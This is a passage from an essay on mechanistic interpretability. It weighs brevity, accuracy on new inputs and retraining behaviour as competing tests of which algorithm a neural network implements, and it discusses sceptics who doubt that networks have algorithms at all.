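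This is another triviality argument. Requiring each operation to belong to a chosen data structure is not enough to answer it, because Seiller puts no limit on the operations that a data structure may contain. When he relates succinctness to Kolmogorov complexity, he assumes a fixed procedure for turning the algorithm into the program. That assumption would make the counting argument work, but somebody then has to decide which operations are basic, which is much like deciding which physical respects count towards similarity.

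Even if true, the claim about generic weights need not apply to trained networks, which are not generic. Furman notes that inactive units and redundant connections can make a network's effective program far simpler than we would expect from its number of weights. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms that we could recover, but suggests that if so, we should be able to describe those algorithms from the training data.

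A network's weights can have a very short description that doesn't help anyone understand how the network gets from input to output. For example, computers usually generate an untrained network's random weights from a short program and a single seed number, which together describe those weights exactly. We also can't use brevity to choose between 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1), because each uses two operations.

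### When the tests disagree

These tests can favour different algorithms for the same network, as they do for the hand-built network. Given the input 0, 1, 0, 200, where one difference is more than 199 times the other, it outputs "no", although the intended algorithm predicts "yes". A longer algorithm with an exception for such cases correctly predicts "no". The intended algorithm therefore does better on brevity but worse on accuracy across all new inputs.

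Geiger and colleagues discuss cases like this, in which an algorithm fits a network almost perfectly. They say that, strictly, the network implements the longer version, which includes the exception. But the simpler version may still explain more, for example if a larger system treats the odd answers as errors and tends to correct them. If we take the longer version as the standard, the network has made no errors to correct.

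The two rescaled versions of network A produce a different kind of disagreement between the tests. Their outputs are identical and the same short description fits both, so neither new inputs nor brevity can separate them, but they count as different algorithms under the learning test. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of retraining has good reason to care about that difference, while one who wants to know what the hidden unit stands for does not.

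### Doubts about algorithms altogether

If no test gives a satisfactory answer, we might conclude that there is no algorithm to find. Morrison lists several writers who deny that we can understand neural networks in terms of algorithms. They include Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, and Terence Horgan, whose argument about different physical states in one nervous system came up earlier.

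Morrison and colleagues say such doubts arise because researchers often fail to find corresponding parts and because many algorithms fit the same outputs. Some sceptics conclude that algorithms are useful fictions, like the earth-centred model of the planets, which predicted their positions but got the causes wrong. Others say an algorithm specifies the ideal answers without describing how a brain reaches them. They recommend other frameworks, such as dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time.

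Seiller's claim about generic weights would support these doubts if trained networks turned out to be like generic ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the opposite conjecture, that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it, which gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true but isn't evidence that it is.

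Networks that learned modular addition contain regular waves that researchers can measure, remove and use to predict the scores, so it is too strong to deny that any network has identifiable parts. Failure to find parts in other networks doesn't show that they are absent, because current methods may be unable to separate them. And when Méloux and colleagues searched small networks thoroughly, the problem was that thousands of explanations passed.

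More plausibly, some networks implement no algorithm simpler than their own weights. The 33 networks that learned 2x + 2 without consistently favouring either way of computing it might be examples. But Morrison and colleagues tested for only two algorithms and acknowledge that there are others, so those networks may be using an untested one.
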